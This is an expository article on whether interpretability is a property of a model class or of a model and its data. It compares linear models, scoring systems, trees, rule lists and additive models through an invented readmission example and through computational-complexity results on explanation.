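# Is Interpretability a Property of a Model Class or of a Model and Its Dataset? Choosing Among Linear Models, Trees and Rules

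## What does it mean to call a linear model, a tree or a list of rules interpretable?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its predictions. A lender may need it to tell an applicant why a loan was denied, and a doctor may need it to notice that a risk score is based on a typing error. Interpretable models are usually contrasted with black boxes, of which large neural networks are the standard example. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines a black box as a formula that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand.

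Linear models with few terms, decision trees and if-then rules are the forms usually called interpretable. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that the literature recognised only this small set. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, still give trees, rule lists, scoring systems and generalized additive models as their examples of transparency. People tend to apply the label to a form as a whole, before they have seen any data. Critics answer that the same form is readable on some datasets and unreadable on others.

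### Six models for eight patients

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days of going home. Its records have forty columns, three of which matter here. All the figures are invented.

| Patient | Age | Diabetes | Admissions in past year | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | yes | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 75 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 78 | no | 1 | no |
| 4 | 71 | no | 0 | no |
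| 5 | 54 | yes | 1 | no |
| 6 | 47 | no | 0 | no |
| 7 | 63 | no | 3 | yes |
| 8 | 58 | yes | 2 | yes |

A new patient arrives, aged 74, with diabetes and one admission in the past year.

A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It is *sparse* if most of the weights are zero. Here 37 of the 40 columns have zero weight, which leaves

score = 0.11 × age + 2.3 × diabetes + 1.2 × admissions

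where diabetes counts as 1 or 0, and the model predicts readmission for any score above 10. The new patient scores 8.14 + 2.3 + 1.2 = 11.64, so the prediction is readmission.

A *scoring system* is a sparse linear model with small whole-number weights, usually on yes-or-no features. One that suits these patients gives 2 points for two or more admissions, 1 point for an age of 70 or over and 1 point for diabetes, and predicts readmission at 2 or more points. The new patient scores exactly 2, so the model predicts readmission. Doctors can calculate such scores at the bedside. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a scoring system for sleep apnea in which an age of 60 or over adds 4 points and being female subtracts 6. They point out that "what if" questions are easy to answer with numbers like these but hard with weights like 53.2 and 41.1.

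A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests in which each path ends in a *leaf* that gives the prediction. The first test here is whether the patient has had two or more admissions. If so, the tree predicts readmission. If not, the next test is whether the patient is 70 or over. The tree predicts no readmission for patients under 70, and it predicts readmission for the older ones only if they have diabetes. The tree has three tests and four leaves. The new patient's answers are no, yes and yes, so the prediction is readmission.

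A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules that the user reads in order until one applies:

1. If the patient has had two or more admissions, predict readmission.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is 70 or over and has diabetes, predict readmission.
3. Otherwise, predict no readmission.

The new patient fails the first rule and meets the second. Rule 2 applies only to patients who don't meet rule 1, and Guidotti and colleagues remark that this dependence can make an ordered list harder to interpret than separate rules. A *rule set* has no order. Here it would contain two separate rules, one for patients with two or more admissions and one for diabetics aged 70 or over, and predict readmission if either applies. The second rule covers the new patient. In a rule set, though, two rules with different outcomes may both fit the same person, and then the model needs a vote or some other tie-break.

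An *additive model* replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve. Say the age curve is flat at 0 up to 60, climbs by 0.1 a year to 1.5 at 75, and stays there. Diabetes adds 1, a single admission adds 0.2, and two or more add 2.2. The model predicts readmission if the total is 2 or more, and the new patient's total is 1.4 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.6. Each curve depends on only one feature, so the model cannot make age matter more for diabetics. The usual example is the generalized additive model (GAM), which can also apply a function to the total, for instance to turn it into a probability.

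All six models classify all eight patients correctly. The scoring system, the tree, the rule list and the rule set agree on every possible patient. The additive model differs from those four only for diabetics aged 68 or 69 with one earlier admission. The linear model with decimal weights differs more. For example, it predicts readmission for a 90-year-old with one earlier admission and no diabetes (a score of 11.1), and the other five do not.

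The forms also overlap. Rudin and colleagues explain that every rule list is a one-sided tree, and that any tree can be turned into a rule list by writing each path to a leaf as a rule. Scoring systems are a kind of linear model, and linear models are a kind of additive model. So it can't be true that every linear model is easier to read than every additive model, because every linear model is an additive model.

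### Class, fitted model and data

"Decision tree" names a *model class*, the set of all possible trees over these features. The tree with three tests is a *fitted model*, the member of that class that a learning procedure selects using the data on the eight patients. Guidotti and colleagues write the procedure as a function that takes a dataset and returns a predictor. "Trees are interpretable" could be a claim about the procedure, the class, or the fitted tree.

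"The data" is also a loose expression. In *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) distinguish several things it can mean. The *dataset* is the eight rows in the table. The *distribution* is the source of those rows, here the mix of patients who come to the hospital. The *domain* is every combination of values that a model would accept as input, including ones no ward has ever seen, such as a 25-year-old with eleven admissions. As the 90-year-old above shows, the linear model and the tree behave alike on the dataset but differently elsewhere in the domain. How often a doctor will notice the difference depends on the distribution.

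### Three senses of transparency

Much of the present argument goes back to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, in which Lipton (2016) complained that researchers call their models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can contemplate all of it at once and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation from the inputs to the prediction. Lipton suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work needed for one prediction, because the size of a tree can grow much faster than the path from its root to a leaf. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has ten tests on each path. A clerk could run it for one patient in about a minute, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind.

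*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Anonymous or heavily engineered features rule this out. Even with plain features, the meaning of a weight can depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may change sign when the model adds indicators for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

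*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on unseen datasets. Deep learning has no such guarantee. The guarantee for linear models still depends slightly on the data, because the solution is not unique if one column is an exact linear combination of others.

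These senses of interpretability depend on data in different ways, which explains much of the misunderstanding. Algorithmic transparency depends mostly on the model class and its training method, so someone can call linear models interpretable in that sense before seeing the dataset. Simulatability depends on the size of the fitted model, and decomposability depends on what the dataset's columns mean.

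*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's senses of transparency as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A linear model over two anonymous columns, "V7" and "V12", is simulatable because a person can work it out by hand in ten seconds, but it is not decomposable because the reader can't tell what the columns mean.

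### The large tree and the small network

Lipton argues from simulatability that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable". What counts as a "reasonable" time to simulate a model is subjective, but human capacity is limited, so people can disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. Linear models, rule lists and trees have no upper limit on size, so each class includes models far too large for anyone to simulate. Because a neural network can be small, Lipton also holds that a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact network.

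A network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has eleven parameters, and a patient person with a calculator can follow it, while a tree with 400 leaves has 399 tests. Lipton's earlier KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, describes a hypothetical linear model with a million features, as might happen in genomics, where the evidence for a prediction is spread over all of them. A summary of the few largest weights would misdescribe that model.

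Lipton also makes an argument that does not depend on a model's size. To match a neural network's accuracy, linear models often need hand-engineered features, and their weights then apply to features that a reader no longer recognises. The network uses raw or nearly raw inputs, which are at least meaningful. Choosing a linear model may therefore mean giving up readable features to get readable weights.

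The argument from size proves that no class contains only readable models. It doesn't show how large trees and networks usually are when both do the same task, because it compares a bad member of one class with a good member of another. Someone who calls trees interpretable can also reply that they only meant small trees, but then the claim depends heavily on size as well as class.

### Counting the parts

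Since studies with people are slow and expensive, researchers mostly measure interpretability by a *proxy*, a quantity computed from the model. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes how researchers often claim that a model class is interpretable and then present an algorithm to optimise within it. The two surveys led by Guidotti and the one by Rudin and colleagues give most of the counts used as proxies.

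| Form | Usual proxies | Value for the models above |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, scoring system | nonzero weights, sometimes their overall magnitude | 3 weights |
| Decision tree | leaves, depth, total nodes | 4 leaves, depth 3, 7 nodes |
| Rule list | rules, total conditions, average conditions checked per case | 2 rules and a default, 3 conditions, 2.25 checked |
| Rule set | rules, conditions per rule | 2 rules, with 1 and 2 conditions |
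| Additive model | number of curves, their smoothness | 3 curves |

These counts make sense as a first approximation when comparing models of the same form, but they have no common unit across forms. The scoring system, the tree and the rule set compute the same function but have 3 weights, 4 leaves and 2 rules, respectively. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) reports all three kinds of count as "model size", which is convenient for plotting but would rank these models by size even though their predictions are identical.

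Leaves and weights also differ in how much of the model a reader needs to work out a prediction. A leaf gives the full prediction for a group of patients, and the reader can reach it using only the tests on one path. Each weight contributes only part of a linear model's prediction, which may depend on all of them. A balanced tree with twenty leaves requires four or five tests per patient, whereas a linear model with twenty weights requires twenty multiplications and a sum.

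*Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes a common measure, "decision complexity", which counts all the nodes of a tree, the features of a regression (plus a constant, if there is one), and the connections of a neural network. With the three features here, the decision complexity is 7 for the tree and at most 4 for the equivalent scoring system. Guidotti and colleagues concluded in 2018 that even when a tree and a set of rules are equivalent, which one seems more complex can depend very much on the reader.

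There is also no agreed point at which a count becomes too high. *Learning Interpretable Models Using Uncertainty Oracles* (2019) observes that some people might accept a tree of depth 15, while others might stop at 10. That difference is large, since a balanced tree has about 1,000 leaves at depth 10 and about 33,000 at depth 15. Even a low count may not be enough to make a model interpretable. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) accepts sparsity as a step in the right direction but denies that it guarantees an interpretable equation.

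### The class claim and the pair claim

The *class claim* is that some model classes are more interpretable than others, regardless of the data. The 400-leaf tree shows that this can't mean every tree is easier to read than every network. A defensible version must either compare the models that a learning procedure would return from each class on the same dataset, or include a size limit in the definition of the class.

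The *pair claim* is that interpretability belongs to a model together with a dataset, so no model class has it on its own. This can mean either of two things, which are easiest to distinguish in symbols. Let *A*(*D*) be the model that procedure *A* returns on dataset *D*, and let *I* be that model's interpretability, however one measures it.

*Dependence through fitting* means only that *I*(*A*(*D*)) changes with *D*, because the data determine which model is fitted. At another hospital, readmission may depend on dozens of interacting conditions, and the same procedure that gave 4 leaves may give 400. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) likewise notes that a very strong constraint on a model is generally possible only when there are few features and the underlying relationship is simple. Capping the size does not remove the dependence. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a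 benchmark comparison, limits the depth of its ordinary trees to keep them simulatable. With a cap like that, a difficult dataset lowers accuracy instead of adding leaves.

The algorithm used to build a tree also affects its size. Rudin and colleagues show two trees for the same benchmark dataset, Monk 2. CART, a classic method that chooses one split at a time without revising earlier ones, produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69.44% test accuracy. GOSDT, which searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, produced one with 9 leaves and 73.15% accuracy. A large tree may therefore result from the algorithm rather than the data.

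*Dependence at a fixed model* is the stronger reading. Here *I* takes two arguments, and for some single model *f* and two datasets *D* and *D′*, *I*(*f*, *D*) differs from *I*(*f*, *D′*). The model is easier to interpret on one dataset than on the other, even though its weights or splits are the same. The KDnuggets essay suggests such dependence with the case of a linear model that has a high weight on a feature that takes the same value 95% of the time. Someone who reads only the weights will think the feature drives the predictions, but it can hardly explain why one patient's prediction differs from another's.

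One of the usual proxies for interpretability also depends on the dataset. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that a fair measure for a rule list may be the average number of conditions a user has to check per case. For the list above, that average is 2.25 on the eight patients. On a ward where nine in ten patients have had two or more admissions, the same three-line list averages between 1.1 and 1.2.

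Some authors define interpretability in a way that rules out the stronger reading. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) compares interpretability to the length of a model's description and calls it "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". On that view the rule list is equally interpretable on both wards, and only quicker to use on one of them. The dataset can still affect interpretability through fitting, since a tree that grows to 400 leaves has a longer description. *GFGE* (2026) defines the interpretability of data separately from that of a model, so an obscure column need not count against the model. Guidotti and colleagues (2025), by contrast, make readable features a main requirement for the model itself. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether to attribute a difficulty both sides recognize to the data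 or to the model.

Statistical theory has so far mostly treated interpretability as a property of the model class. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) represents it as a restriction to a subset of classifiers that somebody judges interpretable, and analyses how the restriction affects accuracy. The results require that the subset not depend on the training sample, and the paper leaves the case where it does as an open problem.

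### A place for the reader

Several authors think that interpretability depends on a person as well as on the model and the dataset. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the units into which people group information "cognitive chunks". A clinician who groups autism and ADHD together as developmental diseases has one chunk where a layman has two, and an expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines interpretability relative to a user and a translation between the model's terms and the user's. A model is interpretable if the user, reasoning from the translated inputs, reaches the same answer as running the model and translating its output would give. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) requires that each concept have the same meaning in the model as it has for the user, and that the model combine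 concepts only in ways the user can work through.

Considering the reader does not by itself favour either claim. Trees might be easier than networks for every kind of reader, in which case the class claim would still hold for any user. But considering the reader does make interpretability harder to separate from the data. If the hospital replaces its diabetes column with eGFR, a laboratory estimate of kidney function, a tree of the same size may remain clear to a kidney specialist but become unreadable to the patient.

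## Can a whole class of models be more interpretable than another?

Lipton's comparison of a large tree with a small network shows that some trees are harder to read than some networks. One class could still be more interpretable than another if its models remain easier to explain as they grow. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They measure how much computation it takes to answer a given question about a single prediction for each class of models. If answering it takes strictly less computation for linear classifiers than for neural networks, they count linear classifiers as more interpretable with respect to that question.

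This is the best formal support for the class claim because the comparison uses no training data. It covers every model in each class and every possible input, so one overgrown tree doesn't refute it.

### Three questions about one patient

Barceló and colleagues study models whose features and predictions are all yes or no. The hospital's scoring system fits this format. It assigns 2 points for two or more admissions, 1 for an age of 70 or over and 1 for diabetes, with a threshold of 2. The new patient, a 74-year-old with diabetes and one earlier admission, scores 2 and so just reaches the threshold.

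The *minimum change* is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the prediction. Without diabetes, the patient would score 1, so the minimum change is one feature. A refused loan applicant who asks how to get approved is asking for a minimum change.

A *minimum sufficient reason* is the smallest set of the patient's features that guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. Age and diabetes add up to 2 points, which guarantees a prediction of readmission however many admissions the patient has had, and neither is enough alone.

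*Counting completions* means fixing some features and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a positive prediction. If a doctor knows only that a patient has diabetes, four combinations of age group and admissions are possible, and three of them, or 75%, reach 2 points. This is also the probability of a positive prediction only if each unknown feature is equally likely to take either value, independently of the others.

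### How the classes compare

These questions can be answered by hand for three features, and complexity theory describes how the work grows when there are hundreds. A problem is in PTIME (polynomial time) if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer. The hardest problems in NP are *NP-complete*, and the known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. coNP is defined like NP, but with proofs of "no" answers. In Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP and coNP, even checking a proposed answer can require solving an NP-complete problem. #P contains problems that involve counting solutions rather than finding one, and complexity theorists believe it is harder still.

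Let *Q*(*C*) be the problem of answering question *Q* for models in class *C*. Barceló and colleagues call *C*₁ strictly more interpretable than *C*₂ with respect to *Q* if *Q*(*C*₁) belongs to one complexity class, *Q*(*C*₂) is hard for another, and the first complexity class is strictly contained in the second. The comparisons therefore assume that these complexity classes differ, as theorists widely believe.

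| Question | Trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The "trees" here are free binary decision diagrams, a slightly wider class in which branches may merge but no path tests the same feature twice. The NP-completeness result in the second row holds even for ordinary trees.

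Trees are easier than networks on every row. For a tree with 400 leaves, a computer can find the minimum change by comparing the patient with each leaf that gives the opposite prediction and counting the conditions the patient fails. No comparable shortcut works for all networks. A network with 40 yes-or-no features has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and in the worst case an algorithm may have to search a large share of them. Linear classifiers are easier than networks on three rows and tie on the fourth. Barceló and colleagues also show, using a finer measure of complexity, that networks with 6 layers are easier than networks with 36 when the weights have limited precision.

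### Trees against linear models

The table gives no overall ranking of trees and linear classifiers, because each is easier on one question.

A minimum sufficient reason is easier to find for a linear classifier than for a tree because each feature contributes separately. A computer can sort the patient's features by how strongly they support the prediction, then fix them in that order until the rest can no longer reverse it. In a tree, a feature's contribution depends on the other tests along the path, so no such order exists. Checking whether one subset of features is sufficient is quick, but 40 features have about 1.1 trillion subsets. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) describes a faster way to find a reason that may not be the smallest, which is to start with all the features and drop each one in turn if the rest still guarantee the prediction. The result contains no unnecessary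 features, though a quite different and shorter reason may exist.

Counting is easier for trees because their leaves don't overlap, so a computer can count the completions that end at each positive leaf and add up the counts. For a linear classifier, it has to count how many combinations of weights reach the threshold, and with arbitrary decimal weights nearly every combination can have a different total. The hospital's scoring system uses small whole-number weights and has only five possible totals, from 0 to 4, so a computer can tally how many combinations give each one. Barceló and colleagues prove that this method works for all linear classifiers with small whole-number weights, but that counting remains #P-complete for networks even with such weights. Scoring systems therefore avoid the one disadvantage that linear classifiers have in the table.

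The ranking changes again for questions about the model as a whole. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares local and global versions of five questions, where the local version is about one prediction and the global version is about every possible input. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is enough to determine the prediction for every input. Finding the smallest one takes polynomial time for trees but is coNP-complete for linear classifiers, which reverses the local result.

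For trees the global version is easier because there is only one minimal set of features, and dropping features in any order leads to it. For linear classifiers it is harder because a feature can have a nonzero weight and still never matter. Suppose a scoring system gives 3 points for repeated admissions, 3 for heart failure and 1 for diabetes, with a threshold of 3. The first two features give totals of 0, 3 or 6, and adding 1 never moves a total across the threshold, so diabetes never affects the result. With many weights, checking whether a feature ever matters requires searching for a combination of the others that falls just short of the threshold.

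Trees are easier than networks on nine of the ten questions and tie on one. Linear classifiers are easier than networks on only four and tie on six. Trees are easier than linear classifiers on five questions and harder on one. Judging by these totals, the claim that a whole class is more interpretable than another seems better founded for trees than for linear models. The totals shouldn't be read as scores, though, because nobody needs the ten answers equally often.

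### Additive models and the domain

All of these results assume yes-or-no features, but real records contain ages, blood pressures and dates. This difference matters for one interpretable class, generalized additive models. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses them over three kinds of domain. In the simplest, each feature has a small fixed set of values, such as five age bands. In the second, features are whole numbers from a range that may be very large. In the third, they are continuous.

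The study also varied the type of curve. Traditional additive models use splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces. Explainable boosting machines use a boosted ensemble of trees for each curve, and neural additive models use a neural network for each.

| Question | Type of curve | Few values | Many whole numbers | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | splines | PTIME | PTIME | PTIME |
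| Minimum change | neural or boosted | PTIME | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | splines | PTIME | PTIME | PTIME |
| Minimum sufficient reason | neural or boosted | PTIME | coNP-hard | coNP-hard |
| Does the model ever need this feature? | splines | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | PTIME |
| Does the model ever need this feature? | neural or boosted | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

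The hospital's additive model shows where the difficulty comes from. The new patient scores 1.4 for age, 1 for diabetes and 0.2 for admissions, and the threshold is 2. To check whether age and diabetes are a sufficient reason, we need the lowest value the admissions curve can take. That value is 0, which leaves a total of 2.4, above the threshold, so they are sufficient. A computer can find the lowest point of any curve by trying every value if the feature has only five. With billions of values, it can still calculate the lowest point of a spline, but finding the lowest point of a curve that a neural network computes is itself a hard problem.

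Checking whether the model ever needs a feature is easier in the continuous case, at least with splines. The diabetes point was irrelevant in the scoring system because of gaps between possible totals. Those gaps disappear when totals vary smoothly, and Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that a feature is then redundant only if its curve is zero throughout.

They found no such dependence on the domain for decision trees, tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks. For trees, this is because a split at age 70 treats all ages above 70 alike, whether the records give age in bands, years or days.

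This is a limited exception to the class claim. Traditional additive models with spline curves remain easy to explain on two of the three questions in the table, whatever the domain. The comparison between neural additive models and ordinary neural networks depends more on the domain. When each feature has few values, the additive version is easier for several kinds of explanation, including minimum changes and minimum sufficient reasons. With large or continuous domains, only the advantage for minimum sufficient reasons remains. The modeller can also influence the result, because sorting ages into bands can make a hard problem easy.

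### Plausible patients and the distribution

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other features, including combinations that no patient has. Suppose the hospital has one column for "any admission" and another for "two or more admissions". A minimum change might then be useless as advice because it sets the first to "no" and leaves the second at "yes".

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, studied explanations that have to hold only for plausible inputs. They paired the classifier with a detector, a second model that labels each input as plausible or implausible. The detector may have to be a neural network, because recognising realistic inputs is often harder than classifying them. With a network as detector, explaining a tree or a linear classifier becomes as hard as explaining a network. For both classes, minimum change becomes NP-complete, minimum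 sufficient reasons becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete and counting becomes #P-complete.

The difficulty comes entirely from the detector. A trivial classifier could give one answer for the patient at hand and the opposite answer for everybody else. Any change to the input would then reverse the prediction, so the only remaining task would be to find the nearest input that the network accepts as plausible, which is hard. A defender of the class claim can fairly reply that the tree itself is as interpretable as before, but the person who wanted useful advice still can't get it efficiently.

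Trees do better than linear classifiers when the detector belongs to the same class as the model. Attaching a copy of the detector tree to each leaf of the classifier tree produces a single, larger tree that is still easy to query. Linear classifiers can't be combined with linear detectors in this way, and finding the minimum change for a linear classifier is NP-complete even when the detector is linear.

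The detector only sorts inputs into plausible and implausible. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use the inputs' probabilities. They relax the definition of a sufficient reason so that the prediction only has to stay the same with probability at least δ, say 95%, when the other features vary according to a distribution. This is closer to what people usually want, but adding a feature can now make a reason worse. For the new patient, if every feature is a fair coin toss, the probability of a readmission prediction is 62.5% with nothing fixed. Fixing the fact that the patient has had fewer than two admissions lowers it to 25%. As a result, dropping features one at a time no longer reliably leads to a minimal reason. Earlier work they cite had shown that finding one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

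The global version averages, over all patients, the probability that the prediction stays the same. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that fixing an extra feature never lowers this average. In the example, fixing whether each patient has had two or more admissions raises it from 53% to 81%. If the distribution is a finite set of records, a computer can also calculate the average by going through the rows. Finding a minimal global reason then takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions quickly, including a neural network. The local version remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

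So the distribution can make trees and networks equally hard to explain. Trees become as hard to explain as networks when a network is used to detect which inputs are plausible. For global probabilistic reasons over a finite set of records, explaining networks takes polynomial time, as it does for trees.

### Why neither is quite the dataset

These results concern the domain and the distribution rather than a particular dataset, so they don't prove the pair claim. The work on additive models concerns the domain. Two hospitals that record the same columns in the same way have the same domain, even if their patients differ completely. The 2024 work concerns a yes-or-no approximation to the distribution, and the 2026 work concerns types of distribution. The finite set of records in the 2026 work comes closest to a dataset, but the theorem holds for every finite set, so it can't show that one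 hospital's records make a model easier to explain than another's. All these papers also start from a trained model, so they don't address dependence through fitting.

Interpretability can depend on the data even when the model is fixed. Suppose a diabetes clinic adopts the hospital's scoring system unchanged. Every patient there has diabetes, so an age of 70 or over is now a sufficient reason by itself. The smallest sufficient reason for the same 74-year-old therefore shrinks from two features to one.

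### Unnecessary conditions in tree paths

The path to a leaf in a decision tree can include unnecessary conditions, although people often call trees interpretable because the path looks like a ready-made explanation. Two of the four paths in this very small tree have such a condition. The new patient's path is "fewer than two admissions, aged 70 or over, has diabetes". The first condition is unnecessary because the tree would also predict readmission with two or more admissions. The path for an older patient without diabetes doesn't need the age condition, because the tree predicts no readmission for anyone with fewer than two admissions and no diabetes.

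Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) showed in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that this redundancy has no upper limit. For example, a tree might check ten warning signs in turn and predict readmission at the first "yes". A patient with only the tenth sign follows a path of ten conditions, nine of them unnecessary. Changing the order doesn't help, because a patient with only the last sign will still follow a path this long.

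Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, measured redundancy in trees and rule sets trained on public datasets. A condition is locally redundant if the rest of its own path implies it, as "over 70" implies "over 60". It is globally redundant if dropping it only adds cases for which other paths already give the same prediction, as with the admissions condition above. Of 196 classification trees built with the scikit-learn software library, 175 had at least one globally redundant condition, and the check timed out on 21. In the affected trees, about a third of the conditions were globally redundant on average.

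Trees built by a program that searches for optimal ones had less redundancy. Of 177 such trees, 135 had some global redundancy, with an average of 10% of conditions redundant. Siala and colleagues take this as a sign that optimal trees reduce redundancy. But the optimal trees were also smaller, averaging 17 paths rather than 35, and were limited to a depth of 7 rather than 9, so size may explain some of the difference.

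Rule sets had few redundant conditions, but their rules often contradicted each other. With the rule learner Orange, about half of all pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same case. The figure was 99% with Boomer, which deliberately combines many overlapping rules for accuracy. When rules conflict, a rule that applies to a case doesn't guarantee the prediction, whereas a tree path always does because each case follows exactly one path.

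Redundancy doesn't change the complexity results, since a computer can remove the unnecessary conditions from a path in polynomial time. It does show that those results measure a computer's effort, because someone who reads the path without software gets a correct reason that may be several times longer than necessary. Barceló and colleagues say that their definition isn't the definitive notion of interpretability, and that they are testing how well a formal notion matches common beliefs about a subjective one.

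### Räz on degrees of interpretability

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, defends the ranking of classes by asking what it takes for a person to understand the function a model computes. Räz takes understanding to mean grasping how the function behaves, for instance by anticipating the result of changing an input or by looking at a graph. This understanding is a matter of degree for Räz, so there is no need to set an exact number of leaves at which a tree stops being interpretable.

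On this account, people understand linear models and trees in different ways. In a linear model, the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. A tree's behaviour in one region gives no information about its behaviour in the others, so the reader has to start from the whole tree, see how it divides up the possible inputs, and then look up the prediction for each region.

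Räz identifies four things that affect how interpretable a model is: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how much a single variable's effect can curve, and how complicated the interactions between variables can be. Neural networks usually do badly on all four. Other comparisons are less clear, because one class can do better than another on one factor and worse on a second. Additive models, for example, allow complicated curves but no interactions, while even a small tree can contain interactions among several variables and still be easy to read. Räz concludes that no single scale covers all models, but that one can say clearly what makes a particular class interpretable.

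Räz accepts Lipton's point that linear models become unmanageable with many inputs, but replies that this is true of every kind of model, so it doesn't count against linear models in particular. Räz also grants Lipton's complaints about unstable weights and engineered features, but classes them as problems with using a model to understand the world. The paper sets those problems aside and focuses on understanding the model itself.

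That position is coherent, but it leaves out much of what the pair claim is about. A linear model that predicts badly, or whose weights mean something different at each hospital, can still be highly interpretable in Räz's sense. Two of the four factors support the class claim, because a linear model by definition has no curves or interactions. The other two, the number of inputs and the size of the model, support the pair claim, because they depend on the dataset and on how the modeller fits the model to it. Räz likewise says that trees are interpretable only when they are small.

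Räz's view of linear models seems to conflict with the finding that they are hard to explain globally because Räz discusses regression and the finding is about classifiers. A regression model outputs the total itself, while a classifier compares the total with a threshold, so an extra point may reverse a prediction near the threshold but change nothing well below it. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz found a similar difference for additive models. Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features, take polynomial time to compute for regression with spline curves but are #P-hard for classification.

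### Does worst-case hardness matter for small models?

Complexity classes describe how the worst-case work grows as problems get larger, but the models that people call interpretable are usually small. A model with three yes-or-no features has only eight possible inputs, so one can list all its predictions whether it is a scoring system, a tree or a network. With 20 features there are about a million inputs, which a computer can still try one by one. At these sizes a computer can solve even NP-complete problems, so the gap between the classes has little practical effect. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they analyze the worst case, and suggest looking for the properties that make a class hard to interpret in practice.

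Later work does this with *parameterized complexity*, which separates the overall size of a problem from quantities that may be small. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) applies it to quantities such as explanation size and the number of rules. For example, finding the minimum sufficient reason for a tree with 40 features is hard in general. But if a doctor only wants reasons with at most three features, there are about 10,700 sets to check, and each check is quick.

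The best reply to the objection is that small size doesn't help every class equally. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un)Interpretable?*, studied ensembles, in which several models vote on each prediction. An ensemble of many models can be hard to explain even when each model has a constant size. For trees, limiting the number of models makes it possible to compute several kinds of explanation in polynomial time. Three trees with four leaves each, for instance, have at most 64 combinations of leaves, so a computer can treat them much like one tree with 64 leaves. For linear models, the same explanations are intractable even with an ensemble of two.

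## Why is the same pattern short in one form and long in another?

The complexity results take a model's size as given, but in practice that size depends on how well the model's form suits the pattern in the data. Three patterns over yes-or-no features, all small enough to check by hand, show why.

The *counting pattern* predicts readmission for patients who have at least three of five symptoms. The *two-pairs pattern* predicts it for patients who have both A and B, or both C and D. The *switch pattern*, "if A then B, else C", predicts it for patients who have both A and B, or who have C but not A.

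| Pattern | Linear threshold | Rule set | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 symptoms | 5 equal weights | 10 rules | 20 leaves |
| (A and B) or (C and D) | impossible | 2 rules | 7 leaves |
| If A then B, else C | impossible | 2 rules | 4 leaves |

Each number is the smallest that works, if every rule in the rule set predicts readmission and a default covers everyone else.

### Counting symptoms

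A scoring system expresses the counting pattern with 1 point per symptom and a threshold of 3. A rule set needs ten rules, one for each combination of three symptoms out of five. Two combinations can't share a rule, because a rule that covers a patient with only A, B and C has to require all three symptoms. Without the condition on C, it would also cover a patient with only A and B.

A tree tests one symptom at a time and can stop at the third yes or the third no. The third yes can come after three tests in one way, four tests in three ways and five tests in six ways, which makes ten leaves. The third no gives ten more, for a total of 20. The argument about rules also shows that no tree can have fewer, because each patient with exactly three symptoms needs a separate positive leaf and each patient with exactly two needs a separate negative one.

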